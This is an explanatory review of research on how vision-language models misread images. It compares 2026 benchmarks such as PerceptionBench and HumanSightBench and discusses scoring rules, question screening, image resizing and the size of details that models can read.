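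*VRIQ* (2026) uses checked descriptions instead of model-written ones. It contains 1,391 IQ-style puzzles, some using abstract shapes and others natural images. For 209 of them, the researchers could describe the visual content without revealing the rule or the answer. They tested 21 models, including three leading systems from 2026, and found large improvements in frontier models, varying by model and type of puzzle. GPT-4o's 8% on Mini-ARC is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

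Putting an image into words can also lose what matters in it. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper subtitled "Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision", argues that this happens on tasks that are hard to describe, because the model discards spatial information before reasoning. Consistent with this, *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning helped models read letters and locate objects in a grid, but often hurt when they had to complete a partly drawn shape or match shapes that differed slightly. On shape tasks like these, a wrong answer in the second stage of Wang and colleagues' test could still come from a poor description.

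### Right answers from wrong readings

All these methods look for the cause of wrong answers, but Kanade and Ganu also checked right answers. They took 150 diagram puzzles from two existing benchmarks and wrote an extra question for each about what the diagram shows, such as how many triangles it contains. Several models solved a puzzle but answered the question about its diagram incorrectly.

They then hand-annotated the written reasoning of the best performer, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. Of its correct final answers, 29% came with at least one perception error, 16% with only reasoning or arithmetic errors, and just 54.8% with no errors.

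A model can misread an image and still answer correctly. If a puzzle asks which of three rows has the most triangles, and the model counts six in a row of seven, it may still pick the right row. A test that looks for perception errors only among wrong answers will therefore miss some. In Vo and colleagues' tree, for example, a lucky answer counts as a success. The 29% comes from one old model on a small set of puzzles, as Kanade and Ganu acknowledge, so it can't serve as an estimate for current models.

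The format of the question also affects accuracy. When Kanade and Ganu turned one of their open-ended counting tasks into multiple choice, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23% to 42%. They conclude that the model used clues in the options, but guessing may be enough to explain the rise. If there were four options and GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it couldn't count the shapes, its expected score would be 23 + 77/4, or about 42%.

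### Why naming a species tests two things

Fine-grained classification is the task of telling apart very similar categories, such as species of albatross or models of airliner. It is a popular test of whether a model sees details, but it also requires knowledge. The model has to make out the shape of a bill or the color of an eye and know which species has that feature.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*) asked InternVL3 multiple-choice questions about the same bird photos at several levels of biological classification. It was right 99.8% of the time about the class (bird or insect), 90.8% about the genus (albatross or gull) and 61.2% about the species (black-footed or Laysan albatross). At lower levels, the visible differences are smaller and the names are rarer, so the decline alone doesn't show whether the model failed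 to see the differences or lacked knowledge of the birds.

To separate these errors, Yu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL's answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the visual vectors to sort images into the right categories. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the information was in the vectors but the model could not turn it into the right name.

| Images | Linear probe on the visual vectors | Model's multiple-choice answers |
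|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 62% | 95% |
| Dog breeds | 79% | 97% |
| Skin conditions | 71% | 61% |
| Remote-sensing images | 93% | 70% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models are limited in familiar domains by how well their visual vectors separate the categories, and in specialized domains by their knowledge of the concepts. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. A probe learns from labeled images and must then choose from a dataset's full list of categories, while a multiple-choice question offers a short list, so the scores of 62% and 95% on aircraft aren't directly comparable. On the remote-sensing images, the probe did better despite its longer list, because the labeled examples had taught it names that the model lacked. Training the models on specialized images also substantially improved their answers.

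A model's knowledge is also uneven within a familiar domain. On true-or-false questions about bird species, LLaVA-1.5 scored nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others, which is worse than guessing. After Yu and colleagues retrained it on data in which every species appeared equally often, it did well on all of them, so no species was inherently too hard to recognize. They found that these species were almost absent from the model's original image training data, and they infer that the unevenness came mostly from the text used to train the underlying language model.

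Visual perception also varies by trait. The benchmark includes questions about visible traits, which don't require a species name. InternVL3 got eye color right 85% of the time but tail shape only 10%, and averaged 47% for colors and 31% for shapes. These questions still require some vocabulary, such as the terms for different tail shapes.

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, studied the same problem by building models and changing one part at a time. They tested the models on photos of flowers, pets, food and everyday objects, each with five possible names, including four wrong ones chosen to be as tempting as possible. They also tracked how well the models answered general questions about images.

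| Change, each added to the previous ones | Naming test | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the projector on image captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Use a better language model (Qwen2 for Vicuna) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Use a better vision encoder (DFN-CLIP for CLIP) | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Train the language model on the captions too | 73.4% | 49.9% |

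The better language model raised the naming score by five points with the same vision encoder, so the encoder had already supplied enough information to pick the right name in some of the cases the earlier model got wrong. The better encoder also raised the naming score by five points but the general score by only about one, so benchmarks of general questions can miss differences in naming ability.

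The effect of the encoder involves more than sight, however, because both encoders learned from captions and so tend to separate things that people give different names. DFN-CLIP also learned from different data than CLIP and takes slightly larger images, 378 pixels a side instead of 336.

Even after all these changes, the model scored 14.5 points below Qwen2-VL, which reached 87.9%. Ghosh and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of pretraining, since Qwen2-VL was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens and their own models on at most about 400 million. They lacked the computing power to test this directly.

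They also compared finished models with their own vision encoders. Molmo scored 68.4% on the naming test, while the CLIP encoder inside it scored 86.7% when used alone. CLIP picks a name by comparing the image with the text of each label, using a text encoder that vision-language models normally leave out. The text encoder gives CLIP knowledge of which name goes with which image, and Molmo has to relearn this, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure how much visual detail Molmo lost.

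### Supplying the name, the evidence or a simpler question

If naming what is in an image takes both sight and knowledge, a tester can supply the name and see what the model still gets wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, testing 21 models on a benchmark of 30,000 questions divided equally into three types.

- Look, then recall: "Where was the woman in the red scarf born?" The model has to find her in the photo, identify her and know the fact.
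- Recall, then look: "What is the person who was born in Oslo wearing on his head?"
- Look at another picture: with a portrait of a singer, "What color was her jacket at the 2010 ceremony?" The portrait doesn't show the ceremony, so the answer depends on a different image.

The models answered first with only the photo and question, then with the names of the relevant people or things, and then with the exact sentence or image that contains the answer, a form of oracle evidence. For questions about another picture, the researchers added a fourth condition, asking directly what that picture shows.

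| Question type | Model | Photo and question | With names | With evidence | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then recall | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 88% | 90% | – |
| Look, then recall | GPT-5.4 | 24% | 77% | 89% | – |
| Recall, then look | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 93% | 93% | – |
| Recall, then look | GPT-5.4 | 32% | 82% | 91% | – |
| Another picture | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 58% | 86% | 95% |
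| Another picture | GPT-5.4 | 57% | 58% | 86% | 93% |

Across all 21 models, giving the models names raised accuracy by about 39 points on the first two types. Once a model had the name, it usually had the facts too, so identification was the main obstacle. Vo and colleagues found the opposite, with most failures coming after recognition. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Vo and colleagues used photos with one clear subject and removed every question that a model could answer without the image, while Ma and colleagues often used photos of several people.

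Some of the photos are from a dataset of celebrities, so GPT-5.4's low scores without names may come from training not to name people from their faces, rather than from a failure to recognize them.

Supplying names raised scores by only about one point on the questions about another picture. Knowing who the singer is doesn't help a model that has no record of the jacket. Scores without help are also suspiciously similar across models, with the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57%. The attached photo may sometimes show the same trait as the missing one, which would let a model answer without knowing the other picture.

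The last two columns come closest to separating seeing from everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of questions correctly when it had the right image but also had to connect it with the original photo and question. It answered 95% correctly when asked directly about the same image, and the nine-point difference measures the difficulty of making the connection. The remaining 5% includes both perception errors and faulty questions. Like the error rate on MemEye's filtered questions, this 5% is probably too low as a general estimate, because the vision-language model that wrote the direct questions could only ask about details it had made out itself.

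## How often do the strongest models misread images that people read easily?

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 95% of the direct questions that Ma and colleagues asked it, each about a single picture. It scored 56% on PerceptionBench, which also covers only what is visible. Both figures can be right, because Ma and colleagues' questions probably left out the hardest details, whereas PerceptionBench was built from mistakes that leading models make. Error rates on these tests depend heavily on how the questions were chosen, and recent tests mostly use hard ones on purpose.

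### Questions built from mistakes

For *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) took the wrong answers that leading vision-language models gave on 42 older benchmarks and looked for the earliest step that failed in each. Suppose, to invent an example, that a model is asked which of two companies grew faster, misreads one bar on a chart, and then does the arithmetic correctly. The earliest failure is the misread bar, so a question built from it would ask only how high that bar is. Like Wang and colleagues' puzzles, this method misses later reasoning errors, but Lin and colleagues were interested only in errors of perception.

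The researchers used the failures to draw up a list of ten perceptual abilities, including counting, reading text, judging depth and recognizing fine detail. They then assembled 3,000 questions, each meant to test one ability and to have a short, unambiguous answer. About 60% of the questions were made by breaking down items from older benchmarks, and the rest are new. A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 99.7% of the 300 verdicts checked.

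When Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released the benchmark in July 2026, none of the sixteen models tested reached 60%. The table gives the leaderboard scores for seven of them, in percent.

| Model | Overall | Fine-grained recognition | Reading text | Attributes | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
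| Claude Fable 5 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 54.8 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 56.9 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 58.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 47.5 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 | 49.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 32.5 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 35.2 | 31.8 |

The overall score is a poor guide to any one skill. The top five models are within five points of each other overall but differ by up to 12 points on reading text. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest overall score but is the worst of the five at reading, while ByteDance's Seed-2.1-Pro is the lowest of the five overall but the best at reading. The differences are even larger on questions about where things are in an image, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% and Seed-2.1-Pro scored 50.0%.

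On average, the models did worst at avoiding what Lin and colleagues call perception-related hallucination. GPT-5.6 Sol got 26.9% of the questions testing this right, the same as the much weaker GLM-4.6V.

### Questions that three people had to get right

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work or interned at ByteDance, based *HumanSightBench* on what people can do. The benchmark has 2,876 short-answer questions, each about one image. Each question had to pass five checks to be included.

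1. The question is clear. Annotators rewrote questions until independent readers agreed on what they asked, for example whether a partly hidden object counts.
2. It has exactly one correct answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer. Reviewers rejected questions that depended on outside knowledge, and they recorded which parts of the image settle the answer.
4. People can answer it. Three ordinary adults, who had not seen any model's answer, each had to give the correct answer within 60 seconds. They could zoom and pan but not crop or enhance the image.
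5. Nobody can work out the answer from the text. This is the text-only check.

These checks remove many of the confusions that made the earlier experiments hard to interpret, so a model's failure here can't be put down to an obscure fact or an ambiguous question. Su and colleagues note that a wrong answer can still come from misunderstanding the task, faulty reasoning, the wrong output format or a mistake by the language model that does the marking, whose decisions they did not audit by hand.

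After the five checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models answered easily. They then tested eight models, and the table shows five of them. A question counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of three tries.

| Ability (number of questions) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination (181) | 46.4 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 32.6 |
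| Reading charts (475) | 55.8 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 39.4 |
| Perceiving color (156) | 37.2 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 53.8 | 35.3 |
| Recognizing characters (484) | 19.6 | 53.9 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 58.7 |
| Recognizing text content (137) | 16.8 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 27.0 |
| Counting (131) | 10.7 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 13.0 |
| All questions (2,876) | 37.2 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 58.4 | 42.2 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination, so the strongest models can now tell very similar things apart most of the time, at least in the kinds of image this benchmark contains. It scored much lower on reading single characters, where Kimi K2.6, an open model that trails it by 23 points overall, did better. Reading makes up 46% of the benchmark, and Qwen-3.8-Max leads on reading as a whole, so including fewer reading questions would widen GPT-6 Astra's overall lead. When Su and colleagues gave the seven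 categories equal weight, that lead grew from 1.7 points to 4.8.

Counting had the lowest average score of the 21 abilities, at 16% across the eight models. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 131 questions. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed 81 of them on every try. One question requires counting the rings in an image that have exactly the same color as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries, and Qwen-3.8-Max answered 39, 34 and 28.

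The ring question also casts doubt on what the benchmark counts as easy. To count 106 rings in 60 seconds, a person has to find and tally nearly two a second while skipping rings of other colors. Under Su and colleagues' rules, reviewers should flag questions that need extensive manual counting, yet this one stayed in. A person can count the rings correctly by zooming in and marking off each one, but few people would call that reading an image at a glance.

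### Two narrower tests

Some of HumanSightBench's categories follow those of BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026 that tests visual skills people develop before they can talk. Its tasks cover telling similar things apart, tracking lines, judging space and recognizing patterns. On LLM Stats' BabyVision leaderboard in June 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored highest of the four listed models, at 68.5%, while Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-27B scored 44.6%. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the models could use tools, such as code that enlarges part of an image. That could matter a great deal, because Kimi K2.6 solved only 42.2% of HumanSightBench and 32.6% of its fine-grained questions, with three tries at each question.

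Most questions in these tests name what the model should look for, such as the rings, the label or the bar. In DiCoBench, each of the 765 multiple-choice questions presents several images at close to 2K resolution, and the model has to find a difference or common feature that the question doesn't name. People often need this in ordinary use, for instance when they ask what changed between two screenshots. A wrong answer on DiCoBench is harder to interpret, though, because the model may have looked in the wrong place, misread the right place, or lost track of one image while reading another.

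### One right answer in three

HumanSightBench's scoring rule, called pass@3, is generous to models. Su and colleagues ran the model three times on each question with the same image and prompt, marked each answer 0 or 1, and kept the highest mark. The score is the average of those marks across all questions. If a label says "12 JUN" and a model answers "18 JUN", "12 JUN" and "13 JUN", it gets full credit, although a person who asked once would have had a one in three chance of getting the right answer.

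GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% is therefore compatible with a single-try accuracy anywhere from about 22% to 65.6%. If the model gives the same answer every time, its single-try accuracy is also 65.6%. If it got each solved question right on exactly one of the three tries, the figure is a third of that, about 22%. If every question were equally hard and the tries were independent, a single-try accuracy of 30% would produce this score, since 1 − 0.7³ is about 0.66.

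Questions with few possible answers gain most from repeated tries. One asks which way a small fox is looking and allows five answers: left, right, up, down or toward the observer. A model picking at random would have a 20% chance of being right on one try and a 49% chance of being right at least once in three.

Retrying helps only if the answers vary, and on the fox question they did not. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered "toward the observer" on all three tries, but the fox is looking left. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents more cases like this, from a benchmark the company built with Scale AI. One photograph shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three tries. These are picked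 examples, and they test what a scene implies as well as what it shows, so some of the errors may be reasoning errors. But another try is unlikely to fix an error that three companies' models made on all nine tries.

A stricter rule gives credit only when all three answers are right. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) scores questions about scientific images this way, with tools allowed, and found that models with similar pass@3 rates could differ greatly in how consistently they got the same question right. The stricter score is more useful to someone relying on a single reply.

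### What happens when the easy questions go

Su and colleagues say they designed their questions to be easy for people and tested them to make sure they were hard for models. As they acknowledge, this means the scores can't be used as error rates for ordinary use.

It makes sense to remove questions that every model answers correctly, because they add the same points to every score and don't help show which model sees better. But removing them also lowers the scores by an amount that depends on how many there were. If GPT-6 Astra would have solved every question that the screening removed, its score over all the questions that passed the five checks would depend on what share of them survived the screening.

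| Share of valid questions that survived screening | GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 over all valid questions |
|---|---|
| All | 65.6% |
| Half | 82.8% |
| A quarter | 91.4% |
| A tenth | 96.6% |

Su and colleagues do not report how many questions the screening removed, which models they used for it, or how often a model had to answer a question correctly for it to count as too easy. Readers therefore can't calculate a figure for the whole pool from the 65.6%. If only a tenth of the questions survived, the model would be about as accurate on the whole pool as Gemini 3.1 Pro was on Ma and colleagues' direct questions.

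The filter in MemEye, the memory test described earlier, had the opposite effect, because it removed some of the hardest questions.

Screening can also change the ranking of models. Suppose two equally good models each solve 80 of 100 questions but make unrelated mistakes. If the test's makers remove every question the first model solved, 20 questions remain. The first model has failed all of them, while the second can be expected to solve 16. The second now looks far better only because the makers did not use it for screening. Randomness reduces this effect a little, because a model that missed a question by bad luck during screening may get it right when asked again, especially with three tries.

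GPT-5.6 Sol's results look like this kind of effect, although they don't prove it. It had the best overall score in PerceptionBench's launch table, ahead of models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and ByteDance. On HumanSightBench it scored 37.2%, behind Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which got 46.2%. The gap is larger in counting, where it scored 62.4% on PerceptionBench and 10.7% on HumanSightBench, even though HumanSightBench allowed three tries. Su and colleagues may have used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen their questions, or their counting questions may involve many more objects, which would fit GLM-4.6V's drop from 31.8% to 4.6%. Either way, a single counting score for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean very little.

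PerceptionBench also selects against models, though earlier in the process. Its makers started from the failures of leading models, so a detail that all of those models read correctly was unlikely to lead to a question. The 40% of questions that were newly written may be less affected, but they were guided by a list of ten abilities drawn from the same failures.

### Different inputs, interested testers

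For HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues resized the images for Qwen-3.8-Max, Seed-Evolving and the older Qwen3-VL, but gave the other five models the originals. GPT-6 Astra's 1.7-point lead over Qwen-3.8-Max may therefore partly reflect this difference in input. Su and colleagues warn that the results don't measure the effect of resizing, since no model was tested both ways. Even the originals may have been shrunk to fit a model's pixel budget before the model read them.

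Both benchmarks come from companies that sell vision-language models, but neither company's model ranked first. Kimi K3 came 1.2 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Moonshot's test, and Seed-Evolving came third of eight on ByteDance's. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company can still influence a test through its choice of categories, screening models and image settings. A developer also learns from its own benchmark which skills to train. Su and colleagues recommend using their results to decide what training data to collect while keeping the questions themselves for testing. Both question sets are public, so a later model's higher score could come partly from training on the same questions.

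In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, outside researchers Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to crop and inspect screenshots, then tested them on PerceptionBench with a crop tool available. Reinforcement learning added about 3 and 7 points over an earlier stage of training on worked examples. The vision encoder stayed frozen during training, so some of the points models lose on PerceptionBench depend on how the language model inspects an image and uses what it finds. Training on interfaces alone recovered a few of those points. Yao and colleagues marked the answers with a different language model from the one Lin and colleagues used, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those in the launch table.

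### How well would people do?

HumanSightBench has no human score to compare with the models' scores. All three reviewers generally had to answer a question correctly for it to be included, so their score on the final set would be close to 100% by design. Su and colleagues made an exception when a reviewer missed a question through an evident slip, but only if a further review confirmed the answer.

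A new group of people would score below 100% on the benchmark. A question that a typical person gets right 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of passing three reviewers, so the benchmark will include questions like that, and one new reader in five will miss each of them. Measuring how far models trail people would require giving both the same images, at the same size, with one try each.

The reviewers could also zoom into the original image as they liked, while each model received the image and the question together. HumanSightBench counts a label as easy for people even if they need to enlarge it to read it, unless the evidence is too small for ordinary inspection. Part of the gap between people and models on small details may therefore exist because people could look again, while models were limited to their first pass. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the viewing conditions were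 not matched.

Kanade and Ganu found that models fell further behind people as visual tasks got harder. They based their tasks on the ones psychologists use to assess visual perception in children and adults, and built them at graded levels of difficulty. The models they tested are from 2025 or before, so the size of the gap is out of date. The pattern still matters when interpreting any benchmark average, because a benchmark made mostly of easy items will show a much smaller gap than one made mostly of hard items.

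### Where newer models have caught up

On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, up from 37.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company, with original images for both. Scores rose from 28% to 84% on tracing lines, from 46% to 83% on fine-grained discrimination, and from 20% to 54% on recognizing characters. Counting rose by only 17 points, to 27.5%. If Su and colleagues did use GPT-5.6 Sol for screening, some of this progress is an artifact, because the benchmark would then consist largely of that model's mistakes. Screening is less likely to explain why the gains were uneven, since it would tend to inflate the newer model's gains on every ability.

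A model has matched people on one test of spatial understanding. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent gets about 20 interior photographs of each of 50 apartments and must draw the floor plans. On a scale where random drawing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586. The human score shows that the task is hard, and a floor plan depends on how rooms connect, so the tie is little evidence of how well the model reads a small label.

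Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer than PerceptionBench's launch table and are not among the eight models in HumanSightBench. Their published scores on visually dense material come from tests that allow tools. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), built by Google DeepMind, tests agents on producing reports, spreadsheets and marked-up images from files such as architectural drawings and clinical scans. Claude Fable 5.2 met 57% of the harder grading criteria, weighted by importance, and Gemini 4 Carbon met 54%. On the scientific images of VIALS-AA, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three tries, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101. Models in that test could run code and look at the images repeatedly, but they still often got questions wrong after inspecting the images at length.

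## How small can a detail be before models miss it?

Benchmarks of real images mix details of many sizes, so their scores can't show the size at which models begin to misread them. To find that threshold, researchers draw their own images, in which they can shrink a target step by step and keep everything else the same.

### From 12 pixels down to 4

In FineSightBench, Li and colleagues placed letters, shapes and small objects, each 4 to 48 pixels across, on a canvas of 448 × 448 pixels, at the upper end of the input sizes common among open models. The model had to identify a target in some tasks and count, order or locate small targets in others. The researchers based the tasks on a test psychologists use to assess people's visual perception.

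The models' recognition of targets improved with size up to about 12 pixels and then leveled off. They still counted and ordered targets poorly when each one was large enough to recognize.

A model may still read some targets that are much smaller than the size at which its accuracy levels off. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) used a kind of eye exam to look for the size at which a model succeeds half the time. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, with a thick red ring around it so that the model didn't have to search. The codes came in ten sizes, with capitals 4 to 128 pixels tall, on plain gray canvases of four sizes. To succeed, a model had to get all five characters right. The table gives the capital height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model succeeded half the time.

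| Model and setting | 1,024-pixel canvas | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, "low" | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

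On the smallest canvas, the models read letters about as small as pixels can show. A capital E needs five rows of pixels, three for its bars and two for the gaps between them. With fewer rows, only shades of gray can suggest the shape. The exam had no text under 4 pixels, so the lowest thresholds may be slightly too high.

Larger canvases raise the threshold mainly because the services shrink them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives the 8,000-pixel canvas at about 2,212 pixels wide, so a 12-pixel letter arrives a little over 3 pixels tall. Vohra and Xu tested this explanation by also shrinking images to the stricter limit of older Claude models, which leaves 1.74 times fewer pixels along each side. If shrinking were the whole cause, the threshold should grow by the same factor. On the largest canvas it grew by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the 4,096-pixel canvas by only about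 1.55. A bigger image can also make the same letters harder to read without any shrinking. Qwen's host leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, yet Qwen's threshold rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across them.

The date on the yogurt label in the fridge photo is close to these thresholds. It is 40 pixels wide, so in a typeface like Arial its letters would be 8 or 9 pixels tall. On a canvas about the size of that photo, most of the models needed text between 6.5 and 9 pixels tall to read a code half the time. The label would also be harder to read than a test code, because it may be curved, shiny or badly lit, and no red ring marks it.

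### Pixels or tokens?

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure a target by how many visual tokens it spans per side in the image the model receives. A threshold in original pixels applies only to one image size and one service. For example, if a model accepts at most 2,500 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels, an architectural drawing of 11,236 × 7,698 pixels shrinks until its 74-pixel-wide symbols are about 13 pixels wide, or 0.4 of a token. The same symbol on a small drawing could span two or three tokens.

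Shi and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, an example of a symbol and asked for the position of every copy. On controlled images, the symbol size at which a model found half of the copies ranged from under 0.3 tokens to 1.28 tokens, or from under 10 pixels to about 41 with 32-pixel tokens. Vohra and Xu's models read letters only 0.15 of a token tall on small canvases, but they had to read a single, clearly marked label, while Shi and colleagues' models had to search among look-alikes and report an accurate position for each copy.

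For Claude and GPT, a token always covers the same number of received pixels, so measuring a detail in pixels or in tokens gives the same answer. The two measures can differ for Gemini, which fits every image into a grid with a fixed maximum number of tokens, and the evidence on which one matters is mixed. When Shi and colleagues raised Gemini 3.8's token budget and kept the image the same, the model found 44%, then 54%, then 71% of targets 8 pixels wide, which suggests that tokens matter. But Vohra and Xu found that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and 0.06 on the largest, so no single threshold in tokens describes it. Their results fit better if Gemini first shrinks large images to a fixed width, about 2,300 to 2,600 pixels at the default setting. If that estimate is right, the yogurt label is about 23 pixels wide when it reaches Gemini 3.8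 Flash, similar to its width when it reaches the newer Claude models.

### What else is in the image

In ordinary photos, small targets tend to come with more clutter. In TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos, the photos for the fifth of questions with the smallest targets contained about 15 other pieces of text on average, compared with about 8 for the fifth with the largest. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore varied quality, size, distractors and position one at a time. They tested five open models, all now old, on reading numbers on a white background.

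To vary image quality, researchers drew numbers at different font sizes and enlarged them to fill the same area. All five models tested improved sharply as the original font size rose from 4 to 8 pixels, and gained little after that. The researchers also found the numbers hard to read below 8 pixels.

Enlarging text drawn at 8 pixels to as much as 5.5 times its size added no detail, yet most of the models tested read the larger copies better. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on 25 million text-reading examples, read the small text as well as the large, so training can remove much of the disadvantage of small size.

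Every model got worse when up to nine other numbers were added to the image as distractors. With nine distractors, Qwen-VL-Chat lost ten points at font size 8 and none at size 12, so the distractors hurt its score where the text was already near the smallest size it could read. Moving the target around the image, with the distractors present, also changed Qwen-VL-Chat's score by up to 58 points.

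The number of details a model has to report also matters. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models 512 × 512 pixel images of colored grids and asked them to write out the colors as numbers. GPT-5-mini copied 97% of 6 × 6 grids perfectly but none of the 9 × 9 grids, although each square in those was 57 pixels wide. Gemini 3 Flash copied 70% of 12 × 12 grids perfectly. At 20 × 20 it copied no grid perfectly but still got 88% of the individual squares right. One wrong square out of 400 makes the whole grid count as wrong, so the score for whole grids falls much faster than the score for individual squares.

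Later models can find more small targets in a single image. Shi and colleagues estimate that, when targets are 1.5 tokens wide, GPT-5.6 could find about 90% of them in images with up to about 130 targets, and GPT-6.1 could do so with more than 300. The limit for Gemini rose from about 16 targets with version 3.8 to more than 40 with Gemini 4.

Searching a crowded picture combines both problems. In WaldoBench, the target usually covers at most 0.1% of the image, or about 3% of the image's width if both are square. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma 4 26B never found it. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 38% of the time, GPT-5.5 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26%, even though these three could zoom automatically. Zooming often didn't help because they got stuck on look-alikes.

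### When a target straddles two patches

A small detail can straddle two patches, just as the date on the yogurt label can straddle two tokens. *Grid2Matrix* shows the effect with grids of colored squares, whose alignment with the 16-pixel patches depends on the number of squares. The researchers trained a small network to recover the colors from the vision encoder's output. It did best on squares wholly inside a patch, less well on those touching an edge, and worst on those split across patches. At 32 × 32, each square fills exactly one patch, and recovery was perfect for both encoders, InternVL3.5's and Qwen3-VL's. At 64 × 64, every patch holds four squares and every square touches an edge. Recovery was worse than in slightly different grids that don't line up with the patches, because those grids leave some squares not touching an edge.

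Moving text by a few pixels can make it readable. Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads pages of text, on pages of increasing length. It read pages almost perfectly up to a certain length. On somewhat longer pages, it read some cleanly and badly garbled others of the same length. The researchers shifted the garbled pages by up to 16 pixels in steps of 2, and the model could read nearly all of them at some position. Choosing the best of many attempts favors the model, but the same method failed on still longer pages, where errors stayed high at every position. On those pages, the problem was the amount of text. When the researchers rendered short and long texts with letters of the same size, the model still read the short ones much better.

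Splitting a detail across patches sometimes helps. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved three-digit numbers across patch boundaries, most of the models they tested read the numbers better when a vertical boundary cut through them than when one patch held the whole number. A single patch has to encode all three digits in one vector, while a vertical cut spreads them over two vectors and splits at most one digit. A horizontal cut splits every digit, and it helped only LLaVA-1.5. A second vector doesn't help encode a colored square, which probably explains why *Grid2Matrix* found the opposite. Whether a split helps or hurts, a shift too small for a person to notice can change the answer. A later version of the study, *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (2026), reports that moving an object by a few pixels can cause a drastic decline in performance.

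### Enlarging the whole image

If the relation between a detail and the patch grid matters, resizing an image should change a model's answers even when it adds no information. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested this on ten open models, from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL, with 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks. They enlarged each image 1.5 to 6 times by interpolation, which fills in new pixels by averaging the old ones. In a second set of tests, they placed the unchanged image on a larger white canvas.

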